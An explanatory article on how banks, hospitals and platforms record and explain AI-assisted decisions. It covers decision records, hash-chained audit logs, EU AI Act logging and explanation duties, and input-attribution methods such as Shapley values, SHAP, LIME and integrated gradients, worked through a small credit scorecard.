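# Explaining AI loan declines, clinical alerts and content takedowns to regulators: audit trails, input attribution and decision dashboards

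## Three AI decisions and who has to explain them

Banks, hospitals and online platforms use statistical models to help decide who gets credit, which patients need attention first and which posts stay up. Each organisation has to explain the results to regulators, its own risk committee, the clinicians or moderators who work with the system, and the person affected. Research on explainable AI supplies part of what they need. The FSI's *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human. This definition covers only the output, but organisations also have to explain the rules, and often the human judgements, that turn the output into a decision.

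An input is a piece of information a model receives about a case, such as an applicant's income or a patient's heart rate. The model turns the inputs into a model score, a number that ranks cases by how likely an outcome is, such as a default, an infection or a breach of the platform's rules. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, usually by computing a score for each category. A threshold is the score at which a case starts to be treated differently. People choose the threshold, and two organisations using the same model can choose different ones.

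### A loan application

An applicant asks a bank for an unsecured personal loan through its website. The bank's software fetches a credit report and feeds it to a model, along with the applicant's stated income and the amount requested. The model returns a score, which the software compares with the bank's cut-off, or threshold. Each bank sets cut-offs to match the risk it is willing to take and chooses where in the process to use scores, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), a guide for the US bank regulator's examiners.

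Other rules apply alongside the score, such as rules on loan size or exceptions to policy. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, lists four results in its lending handbook: automatic approval, automatic decline, recommended approval and recommended decline. Most unsecured applications end in automatic approval or decline. A recommendation generally goes to manual underwriting, where a member of staff examines the file and decides.

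Suppose a bank automatically approves applicants who score 680 or more and declines those who score below 600. For scores in between, its software recommends approval or decline, with 640 as the dividing line. The software recommends declining an applicant who scores 622, an underwriter opens the file and agrees, and the bank sends a refusal. If the underwriter had approved the loan, that would have been an override, a person's decision to go against the model's output. In lenders' terms, a low-side override approves an applicant the score would decline, and a high-side override declines one the score would pass. In 1997 the OCC was already advising banks to specify who may override a credit score and under what circumstances.

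A person can intervene most obviously at the underwriter's desk, but the applicant can also correct a wrong income figure, managers can move the cut-off, and someone can reopen the file after a complaint. If an applicant scores 590, however, nobody intervenes between the form and the refusal. Many bank managers prefer automated routes where possible because they cost less, and the OCC concludes that this makes the criteria at each decision point extremely important.

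### A sepsis alert

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how two emergency departments at UC San Diego use a model called COMPOSER to predict it. Once an hour, software collects each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications from the electronic record. A neural network uses these to score the patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. If a patient's data differ too much from the training data, the model outputs "indeterminate" instead.

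The team set the threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases. The software records the score and the inputs that contributed most to it in the patient's record, but no alert appears until a nurse opens the chart. The alert shows those inputs and offers three responses: no infection suspected, sepsis treatment or workup already in progress, or will notify a physician immediately. If the nurse closes the chart without choosing one, the alert counts as unacknowledged. Choosing "no infection suspected" silences the alert for 8 hours, and choosing either of the others silences it for 12. A physician decides whether the patient gets antibiotics.

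Hospitals arrange these steps differently. The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely available product built into electronic records. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined a version that produces a new score every 15 minutes. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means more risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. Each health system picks its own threshold for a warning. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* argues that this choice should depend on intensive-care beds and staff as well as on the model's accuracy. On that view, the same score could trigger a warning in one hospital but not in another, and both hospitals could defend their thresholds.

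An alert can also depend on more than one model. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version of COMPOSER in which a score above 0.75 triggers an alert immediately. For scores between 0.50 and 0.75, a language model first lists possible diagnoses, and the nurse gets an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model also finds a suspicion of bacterial infection. Anyone explaining that alert has to account for both models and both thresholds.

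### A removed post

Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the UK's communications regulator, describes what typically happens when a user uploads a video. Software compares the video with databases of known prohibited material and blocks it if there is a match. Otherwise the video goes live, usually within seconds. A classifier or another user may later flag it, which puts it in a queue for a human moderator. On some services, and for some kinds of content, the software removes the video without waiting for a moderator, who may or may not review it afterwards. The uploader can usually appeal, and the platform can restore the video. Some services run their classifiers before publication instead.

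On Facebook and Instagram, one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system determines whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to reviewers (Meta, 2022). Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) gives the rough rule. If the system rates a violation as nearly certain, it may remove the post. If a violation is less certain, it puts the post in the review queue, ranked by how fast the post is spreading, how severe the harm would be and how likely a violation is.

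People are doing less of this work. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever newer systems have consistently outperformed the existing ones in tests. People still make the most complex and high-impact decisions, such as final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts, and users can still appeal. If a classifier removes a post at high confidence, the appeal may therefore be the first point at which a person could look at the case.

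The software can refuse a loan or delete a video itself, but after a sepsis alert, a person has to treat the patient. The nurse and the physician therefore need the reasons for the alert before they act, in the minutes available, while the borrower and the user get their explanations after the decision. An explanation that works well in one of these situations could be useless in the other.

### Who asks what

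Several audiences can expect an explanation of the same decision, and they want different things from it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) says that regulators and auditors look for formality and accountability, which may clash with the simplicity end users want and the trust managers hope to build.

| Audience | What they ask | An example from the three cases | What helps to answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
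| Risk committee | Does the system work, and who controls it? | Who approved the cut-off of 640, and how often do underwriters lend below it? | Totals and trends, with a named approver for each change |
| Regulator | Was this decision lawful, and is the pattern of decisions lawful? | What were the grounds for this refusal, and do similar applicants get similar answers? | Single files, and the means to compare thousands of them |
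| Clinician | Should I act on this alert now? | Has the score risen because of a new result, or one the team has already dealt with? | A few reasons and current data, on one screen |
| Trust-and-safety lead | Do we apply the policy consistently, and where do errors cluster? | Does the classifier wrongly remove more posts in one language than in another? | Samples of decisions, sorted by rule, language and reviewer |
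| Affected person | Why, and what could change it? | Which facts counted against me, and who can look again? | Short reasons and a route to a person |

For lending, the split between borrower, manager and regulator follows *Explaining why the computer says 'no'* (2019), an article published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and written by its staff and the Bank of England's. They expect even a sophisticated borrower to prefer a short summary of what drove the decision to a full account of a complex system. The manager who answers for the model needs to understand far more about it and must ensure that testing and controls are in place. The regulator wants evidence that this accountability works. These are the informed opinions of officials after a workshop, and they acknowledge that what individuals want from an explanation still needs to be worked out.

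Inside a bank, the roles divide further. *HADA* (2025), a design for keeping a bank's AI tools in line with its goals, maps the people around a loan-decision model. The executive responsible for risk appetite and regulatory limits sees enterprise-wide risk dashboards and gives final approval to new decision models. Others edit performance targets, register new model versions or rule on the use of sensitive attributes. Staff from credit risk, compliance and data science checked the map in three workshops, so it reflects the bank's view of who matters.

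The clinician's question is the most pressing and the hardest to answer. According to *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), clinicians should trust a system when it is correct and rely on their own judgement when it is wrong. That standard is demanding because nobody at the bedside yet knows whether the system is correct. The FCA article argues for caring less about explanation in medicine, because a critically ill patient who needs an accurate diagnosis may be unwise to give up any accuracy for an explanation. This seems right for a patient choosing between two systems, but it is less helpful to a nurse who has one system, knows that it raises false alarms, and must decide whether the current alert is another.

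Clinicians also ask for information that no model contains. One doctor in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) wanted to know what other medical decision-makers were doing, so as not to work against them. Another wanted to see medication costs next to the AI's output to judge what a patient could afford.

On platforms, the lead's work starts with errors in moderation decisions. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), covers whether decisions by people or machines are consistent, fair and accurate. The errors it lists include acting against a post that broke no rule, failing to act on one that did, and taking the wrong action. The lead can learn very little about any of this from a single removal, but that removal is the only one that matters to the user.

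The table leaves some people out. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) adds the lawyers who represent borrowers, patients or staff, and who need different information than their clients do. It also treats the physician as a buffer between the AI's recommendation and the patient, someone who needs enough information to contest a bad recommendation and understand their own liability.

### Three things people call an explanation

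Some of the friction between these audiences arises because people use "explanation" to mean an account of a model in general, of one output, or of the whole decision process, including the people involved.

The technical literature mostly deals with the model and its outputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes global explanations, which cover the whole system, from local ones, which answer questions about a particular case, such as "Why did my loan get rejected?" According to the book, a global explanation is often impossible for a complex model, but a local one can be given in somewhat sound ways. The usual tool for local explanations is input attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs according to how much each contributed.

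Jung and Bracke (2019) make finer distinctions in a Bank of England staff blog post about a model of mortgage default. A customer asks what drove the rate on their own mortgage. A manager asks what drives the model's predictions in general, and how a new model differs from a simpler, older one. A manager or a regulator may also ask how the predicted risk changes as one input changes, and what the model will do with cases unlike any in its data. Jung and Bracke think this last question is the hardest to answer, because a complex model has no simple line to extend to new cases. These distinctions are useful, but they all concern the model and leave out the underwriter.

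*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out what organisations should explain when a person plays a meaningful part in a decision, including how and why that person reached a judgement with the AI's help. Organisations should also tell people whom to contact for a human review. The ICO's labels can mislead, because it uses "process-based" for evidence of good governance in the design and use of a system and puts the human judgement in a particular case under "outcome-based". An account of the whole decision process, in the sense meant here, needs both kinds of information.

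These accounts can differ widely, as the case of the applicant with 622 points shows. The bank may correctly say that missed payments lower the score more than anything else across all its customers, but that doesn't help an applicant who has never missed one.

The bank then runs an input attribution, which shows that high card balances took 30 points off the score compared with an average applicant. This is also correct, and it gives the applicant some information about their own case. But the bank's credit committee raised the cut-off from 620 to 640 last month. Under the old cut-off, the same underwriter would have received the opposite recommendation for the same file. No attribution of the score can show this, because the cut-off is not an input to the model. It also can't show whether the underwriter read the payslips the applicant sent in, or accepted the recommendation within four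 seconds. And if the credit report mistakenly included the card balances of a stranger with the same name, the attribution would still be a correct account of the model's output.

To answer these questions, the bank needs a decision record, which is the stored entry for one decision with its inputs, model version, output, rule, human action and final outcome. A good record lets the bank establish that the committee approved the new line, which version of the model ran, and who opened the file and for how long. The bank may still not know why the model gave this applicant a score of 622 rather than 650.

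The same gap exists in the other two cases. A patient's risk score rises through the afternoon, but no alert appears because a nurse chose "no infection suspected" at noon, which suppresses alerts for eight hours. An attribution of the score would list heart rate and lactate but not the nurse's choice. On a platform, an attribution might identify the two words that made a classifier rate a post as probable hate speech. The user wants to know why the platform removed the post instead of demoting it or sending it to a reviewer, and that depends on the enforcement system's rules.

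## The decision record: what is logged and what it can prove

Regulators and borrowers' lawyers usually review a decision months later, when the underwriter has forgotten the file and the bank may have replaced the model, so they have to rely on the decision record. How much the record can prove depends on which fields the bank kept. The simplest way to see what a field is for is to consider what the record couldn't prove without it.

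### A loan refusal, field by field

The table shows a made-up record for the applicant who scored 622. Seven weeks after the refusal, the credit bureau finds that the card balances belong to someone else with the same name.

| Field | Sample entry | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the model saw them | Income €2,900 a month; loan €12,000; card balances €9,400; missed payments 0 | Did the model work from the right facts? |
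| Source and time of each input | Card balances: credit bureau, 14 September 2026, 10:41. Income: application form, unverified | Who supplied the wrong figure, and could the bank have known? |
| Model version | Scorecard 7.2 | Did similar applicants face the same model? |
| Threshold version | Cut-offs 600/640/680, in force since 20 August 2026; approver: credit committee | Would the applicant have got a different recommendation a month earlier? |
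| Output | 622 | How close was the case to the line? |
| Rule that fired | Score 600–639: recommend decline, send to underwriter | Did the score lead to the refusal, or some other rule, such as a limit on loan size? |
| Explanation shown | To the underwriter: "High card balances, −30 points" | What did the underwriter know when deciding? |
| Human action and stated reason | Underwriter 118 opened the file at 11:05:10 and agreed at 11:05:14; payslips unopened; reason: "agree with score" | Did anyone look at the case before the bank refused it? |
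| Final outcome | Declined; letter sent 15 September | Did the bank act on the recommendation, and what did it tell the applicant? |
| Later corrections | 2 November: bureau removes the stranger's account; new score 655; underwriter approves | Did anyone put the mistake right, and when? |

The record needs to contain the inputs the model received, which may differ from what the applicant typed because software often converts data or fills gaps before scoring. If an applicant leaves "years in current job" blank and the software substitutes the average, say 6.4, a bank that keeps only the form will have no record of the value the model used.

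Timestamps matter most in hospitals, where a chart may list a test result under the time the blood was drawn. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 13:10, the model scores the patient at 13:30 and the laboratory reports a high lactate at 13:55. Anyone who reads the chart the next day will see a high lactate at 13:10 and wonder why the model missed it. Only a record of when each value reached the model can show that the result arrived after the score. A platform has a similar problem when a user edits a post after the classifier has scored it, so the platform has to keep the text that was scored.

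Version numbers are useful only if the bank also keeps the versions they refer to. A log entry that names "scorecard 7.2" proves very little if that scorecard has been deleted. The bank should also store the explanation it showed rather than recalculate it later, because newer software or a different comparison group could produce different reasons for the same score.

Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, tested how much a fuller record adds in software deployment, where a gatekeeping program accepts or rejects proposed changes to a computer system. Chernov compared the program's ordinary log with a purpose-built decision record on six audit questions, including which option the program chose, what else it considered and whether an auditor could re-derive the choice. The record contained enough information to answer all six questions, and the log enough to answer two. This evidence is weaker than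 it looks because the designer of the record also picked the questions, and several of them concern rejected alternatives, which matter less for a loan.

Chernov's design calls for seven kinds of content in each record, but the printed sample shows that the prototype stored only three in full. It stored three more in part and omitted the circumstances at the time of the decision. The record was still enough to answer every question on the list, so a bank that checks its records against a fixed list could miss a gap that matters when someone asks a different question.

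### Replaying a decision and describing one

The simplest check on the sample record uses only the record itself. The score of 622 lies between 600 and 640, so the software should have recommended a decline, and it did. Chernov checked ten decisions this way and re-derived all ten. The check proves that the recommendation follows from the recorded score but not where the score came from, so the record would also pass if someone had typed in 622 by hand.

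To test the score itself, the bank has to replay the decision. It loads scorecard 7.2, feeds in the stored inputs and checks whether the score is 622 again. It needs the model file, the code that prepared the inputs and any outside data the model consulted, as it stood that morning. Replay also lets the bank change one input and hold the rest fixed. If it replaces the stranger's card balances with the applicant's own and gets 655, it has shown that the bureau's mistake pushed the applicant below the cutoff.

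A description can do neither of these things. It might explain that the scorecard weighs income, balances and payment history, and include a diagram showing where the underwriter comes in. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) draws this distinction for the EU AI Act, whose technical documentation must explain how a system's software components fit together. That shows an inspector how the system works in general, but not what happened on one occasion. A description is useful for training staff or reviewing a design, but it could be entirely accurate about the system even if the bank handled this applicant's file differently.

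Replaying a decision is easy for a scorecard, which is a fixed formula, but harder for a language model. Mahale reports an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which one prompt, sent 1,000 times at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness, produced 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words) before diverging. They differed because servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group slightly changes the arithmetic. With software that removes this effect, all 1,000 answers were the same, although a new graphics chip or software version can still change the result.

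This applies to the later version of COMPOSER, in which a language model lists possible diagnoses before some sepsis alerts. A hospital that stored only the prompt and the model's name could get a different list on replay, and therefore a different alert, so it needs to store the list itself. To test how a different laboratory value would have affected the alert, it also needs details of the hardware and software and a record of how the system generated its random numbers. Mahale points out that recording the random numbers takes no extra work if engineers plan for it, but is impossible to add afterwards. The full list of requirements is meant for AI agents that take many steps, and no provider has yet tried to meet it.

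### Making alterations visible

The bank controls its own records, so an outsider needs a reason to believe nobody has rewritten them. A hash chain is the usual way to provide one. A hash function, written H, turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

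The chain starts from an agreed value, h(0), such as a row of zeros. The software joins h(0) to the first record, puts both through the function and stores the result, h(1), beside that record. It then joins h(1) to the second record to get h(2), and so on:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

Each code therefore depends on every record before it. Suppose the log has 1,000 entries and someone changes the underwriter's review time in entry 400 from four seconds to four minutes. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets a value for h(400) that doesn't match the stored one. The forger can overwrite the stored h(400), but then h(401) no longer matches, because the software calculated it from the old value. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate all 601 codes from entry 400 to the end.

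An ordinary computer can do that almost instantly, so a chain kept only on the bank's servers is poor protection against tampering by the bank or any employee with full access. Someone outside the bank needs a copy of the latest code. If an auditor already holds h(1000), the forged chain ends in a different value and the auditor can see that something has changed. The copy also exposes deletions at the end of the log. Without it, someone could remove the last 50 entries and leave a valid chain of 950. If the bank sends out a copy once a day, up to a day's entries remain open to rewriting.

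Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, proposes a log of this kind for decisions such as insurance appeals and loan modifications, using the standard hash function SHA-256. The system writes an entry as each step happens. Seck argues that the common practice of piecing together an audit trail afterwards from prompts and outputs gives evidence of how the system behaved but not of its reasoning. Writing entries immediately leaves less room to revise the record later. But when a language model performs the step, the entry contains the model's own account of its reasoning, which may not describe what actually produced the output.

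An unaltered log can also be wrong from the start. The stranger's card balances went into the chain on 14 September, and the chain will preserve them for as long as it exists. The clock may have been wrong, or the underwriter may have given a false reason. The log may also be incomplete, since no entry is made if a branch employee talks someone out of applying or a software fault skips the logging step. Auditors can't detect any of these problems from the hashes, so they have to compare the log with something outside it, for instance by checking the number of refusals against the number of letters sent.

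If the bank needs to correct the September entry in November, it should add a new entry that points back to the old one. Editing the old entry would break the chain and destroy the evidence of what the underwriter saw.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides this duty between the provider, which builds or markets a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a scoring model is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both.

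*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed most of these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses of AI listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

| Article | Duty | Start date for credit scoring |
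|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider builds the system so that it can log events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| 18 | Provider keeps technical documentation for ten years | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Provider keeps logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 26(6) | Deployer keeps logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Deployer explains individual decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026 |

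Article 12 of the AI Act, "Record-keeping", requires logs to cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. These requirements appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act. All three purposes concern how the system performs overall, so a provider could serve them with a log that doesn't explain any single refusal.

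The Act sets minimum log contents for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for credit scoring and does not require a bank or its vendor to record the cut-off, the explanation shown or the underwriter's reason.

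The Act leaves the details of logging to a technical standard, and companies that follow an officially recognised standard are presumed to comply with the Act. Mahale found that the European Commission's request to the standards bodies has only a two-sentence specification for logging, which refers back to the Act by requiring the standard to cover everything in Article 12. A draft, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment until 20 August 2026. The drafters may well be more specific than their instructions, but drafts at that stage are not public, so a bank designing its records now can't look up which fields the standard will require.

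The Act's minimum retention periods also fit badly with the questions people ask. A provider must keep the general description of its system for about twenty times as long as the logs of what the system did. An applicant who discovers the bureau's mistake eight months after a refusal could find that only the description remains. Financial institutions may have to keep logs for longer, because Article 19 makes the logs part of the documentation they keep under financial services law. Mahale observes that those older rules were not designed for tracing the cause of a particular output.

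### Is there a right without a record?

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and for the main elements of that decision (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

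Mahale reads this narrowly, as requiring the deployer to explain how it used the score in the procedure and what the score determined, but not how the model produced it. The bank's most important fields are then the rule, the cut-off, the human action and the outcome, and input attribution matters less. A court might read the requirement more broadly and count the main factors behind a score among the "main elements" of a refusal.

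Mahale's larger claim is that for sixteen months people have a live right to an explanation while nobody has a duty under the Act to keep the record it would rest on. Mahale dates the right from 2 August 2026 and the logging duties from December 2027. Both dates are correct, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, part of an online edition of the Act, still gives August 2026 as the start of the right, but it is much less certain that the right is live.

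The text published in the Official Journal of the European Union postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, except for one paragraph about guidelines. Section 1 contains Article 6, the rule that makes the uses in Annex III high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 cannot apply to any before then. A borrower could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, that the legislators changed many dates but not this article's, and that its start date would be pointless if the right had no effect for the first sixteen months.

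The bank has a better argument in Article 111(2). For high-risk systems already in use before the new rules start in December 2027, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this would exempt the bank's current scoring system from Article 86 until the bank makes such a change. The borrower's best answer is that the official explanation of this paragraph covers certification and further sales of existing models, and doesn't mention people's right to an explanation. But the article's wording is broader, and on the text alone the bank seems to have the stronger case.

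The courts may not settle this soon. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, found two cases in which national judges had asked the EU's Court of Justice about Article 86, and concluded in May that neither could succeed under that article yet. In one, a Bulgarian consumer who didn't pay a phone company challenges its automatic calculation of fees (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). Phone bills are not among the uses in Annex III. In the other, the judge asks, among other things, whether an expert satisfies the right to an explanation by checking the AI's result against their own professional skill and experience (the question is reproduced by EU Law Radar). If the answer is yes, a bank might only need to say that its underwriter reviewed the decision.

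Mahale's claim that no record is required is true only of the AI Act. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of some fully automated decisions. Mahale acknowledges not having analysed how Article 86 and the GDPR fit together. The mismatch will remain after logging becomes compulsory in December 2027, because the Act still won't specify what a credit system's log must contain, and a provider or deployer may be free to delete the log after six months.

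Whatever its start date, Article 86 is certain to cover only one of the three decisions, the loan decline. Annex III lists credit scoring, and it still applies when the file goes to an underwriter. According to Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk.

A sepsis model would normally count as a medical device in the EU. The law firm Cooley places medical devices under Annex I, which Article 86 doesn't cover. But Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so it might cover a hospital that used the score to decide whom to see first. Annex III doesn't include ordinary content moderation, though users whose posts a platform removes have a separate right to a statement of reasons under the Digital Services Act.

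### What logging costs

Disk space rarely limits logging for numerical models. A hospital that scores 500 patients for sepsis every 15 minutes produces 48,000 scores a day, or nearly nine million in six months. At five kilobytes per score, six months of records take up about 44 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory card.

Language models can require far more storage to log. Mahale would ideally have the system store the probability of every possible token at each step, or a summary of those probabilities, so that a replay can follow the original as closely as possible. With 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes for each probability, a 500-token answer takes up 100 megabytes, against a few kilobytes for the text alone. Mahale expects organisations to negotiate a weaker requirement and accepts that they would still get results, though less precise ones. These are reasoned estimates, not measurements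 from a working system.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a record detailed enough for replay contains someone's income, blood results or deleted posts, and the longer it is stored, the greater the chance that it leaks. The GDPR bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* shows that data protection law can override even the six-month minimum. Mahale proposes keeping logs for the same ten years as the technical documentation, but concedes that this raises an unresolved question under the GDPR.

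A bank can compromise by keeping the score, versions, rule and human action for years while deleting the detailed inputs sooner. It can still show what it decided and under which rule, but no longer recompute the score. Deletion must also leave the hash chain intact, so the bank can store the personal data separately and put only a hash of it in the chain. It should add a long random number to the data before hashing, and delete that number along with the data. Otherwise someone could hash every plausible income until one matched.

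The fields in the sample record may also be spread across several companies. The credit bureau has the original report, a vendor may run the scorecard, and the bank has the cut-offs and the underwriter's notes. The Act requires providers and deployers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so nobody has to hold the complete record. But Article 86 makes the bank alone responsible for explaining the decision. Mahale proposes that every company use the same case number and that the documentation list who holds each part. No company can arrange this by itself, so the bank would have to write it into its contracts before the first application arrives. If it doesn't, and the vendor deletes its logs after six months, the bank can still tell the applicant that a score of 622 was below the cut-off, but it can't check whether the score was correct.

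## Input attribution: which inputs drove a decision

The 30 points for high card balances in the sample record came from comparing the applicant with an average applicant. If the bank's software had used a different comparison, it could have produced a different number, or even a different main reason, from the same model and file.

Attribution has to measure an input's effect against a baseline, and that effect often depends on the other inputs. A small scorecard can show this problem and the usual solution.

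### Dividing up 210 points

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula:

Score = 700 − 80U − 60L − 40UL − 30Y

U is 1 if the applicant uses most of their card limit, L is 1 if they have paid late, and Y is 1 if their credit history is short. Otherwise each is 0. The term 40UL subtracts another 40 points if the applicant has both high card use and late payments. An applicant with all three problems scores 490, which is below the cut-off of 600, so the lender refuses the loan.

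A flawless applicant scores 700, which is 210 points more than this applicant. The short history accounts for 30 of those points, but another 40 come from the combination of high card use and late payments and don't belong to either alone. If the lender starts from the flawless applicant and adds high card use first, the score falls by 80 points, and adding late payments then lowers it by another 100. In the opposite order, late payments lower the score by 60 and high card use lowers it by 120.

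The Shapley value is an input's average contribution over all orders in which the inputs could be added. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among its players. Three inputs can be added in six orders, and card use comes before late payments in half of them, so its Shapley value is the average of −80 and −120, or −100. The value for late payments is −80 and for the short history −30. The three values add up to −210, the gap between the two applicants.

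The general formula for the share of input j, out of n inputs, is:

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that excludes j. v(S) is the score of a record with the applicant's values for the inputs in S and the values of the baseline, or reference case, for the rest. Here the baseline is the flawless applicant. The first bracket is the fraction of all input orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j, and the second is the change in the score when j is added to S. For card use there are four sets: the empty one (weight 1/3, change −80), late payments (1/6, −120), short history (1/6, −80) and both (1/3, −120). The changes, multiplied by their weights, add up to −100.

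The lender may prefer to compare the applicant with someone who got the loan, which is one of the methods described in US rules on loan refusals. Suppose that person has high card use but no other problem, and just passes with a score of 620. Card use is high for both people, so its share is 0. The whole penalty for the combination is now attributed to late payments, which become the main reason with a share of −100. The short history keeps its share of −30.

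A counterfactual explanation instead shows which change to the inputs would have changed the decision. Without the high card use, this applicant would score 610 and get the loan, but without the late payments, the applicant would score 590 and still be refused.

| Question | High card use | Late payments | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why 490 and not 700, like a flawless applicant? | −100 | −80 | −30 |
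| Why 490 and not 620, like someone who passed with high card use? | 0 | −100 | −30 |
| What if this problem alone disappeared? | 610, approved | 590, declined | 520, declined |

Even choosing "an applicant who just passed" as the baseline doesn't determine the main reason. One such applicant, with late payments and a short history but low card use, scores 610. Compared with that person, card use accounts for the entire 120-point gap. All of these answers are arithmetically correct, so "main reason" has no single meaning until the lender fixes both the baseline and the question.

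This also happens with realistic models. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records for five populations and trained a model on each. They then compared 400 refused applicants per population with people who had narrowly passed. When they changed the comparison group from 50 of these people chosen at random to the 50 most similar to the applicant, the leading reason changed for 32% of applicants. Errors in the model changed the leading reason much less often. The true risk formula, which they had written for the simulation, gave the same leading reason as the trained model for 93% of applicants.

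In the most extreme case, the applicant had used 53% of their card limit and had an account at least 90 days overdue. Compared with randomly chosen applicants who passed, late payments explained more than the whole gap, and card use counted very slightly in the applicant's favour. The similar applicants who passed had all paid late too, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so card use became the largest factor. The 32% figure comes from invented borrowers and could be higher or lower in a real portfolio.

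### SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients

The exact calculation soon becomes too long, because three inputs need eight mixed records for each baseline but 20 need more than a million. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, usually samples the records instead, although quick exact methods exist for some models. It also replaces the single baseline with a background dataset, often a sample of past applicants, and averages the results. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under the GDPR, includes a typical chart. The average applicant has a "good credit" score of 0.7, and the chart shows how each input contributes to a refused applicant's lower score of 0.32.

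The choice of baseline still matters after averaging, but its effect is harder to see. If the background consists of equal numbers of the two near-passing applicants above, who scored 620 and 610, the shares are −60 for card use, −50 for late payments and −15 for the short history. If it has twice as many applicants like the one who scored 620, late payments have the largest share, at −67, compared with −40 for card use. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists the random choice of input sets and the training of the model as further sources of variation. A bank that runs SHAP twice on one file may therefore get two slightly different answers, which is another reason to store the explanation it gave.

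LIME, published in 2016, looks at how the model behaves close to the applicant. It makes many altered copies of the record, scores them all with the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the aim as finding the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the model, z is an altered copy, π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original and Ω(g) is a penalty for complicated formulas. If LIME counts only copies with a single change in the scorecard example, and the penalty is negligible, it gives −120 for card use, −100 for late payments and −30 for the short history. These add up to −250, because the 40 points for the combination now count twice. LIME hasn't made a mistake. Its numbers are slopes, which show how the score reacts to each input, and slopes don't have to add up to the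 gap.

Integrated gradients is a method for models whose output changes smoothly, such as neural networks. It moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the applicant x and adds up how strongly the output responds to each input along the way:

IG(j) = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα

If the scorecard's inputs could vary continuously from 0 to 1, integrated gradients would give −100, −80 and −30, the same as the Shapley values. The two methods agree here because the scorecard's only interaction is a simple product, but they can differ on other models. Integrated gradients is unsuitable for decision trees because their output jumps at certain input values and is flat everywhere else.

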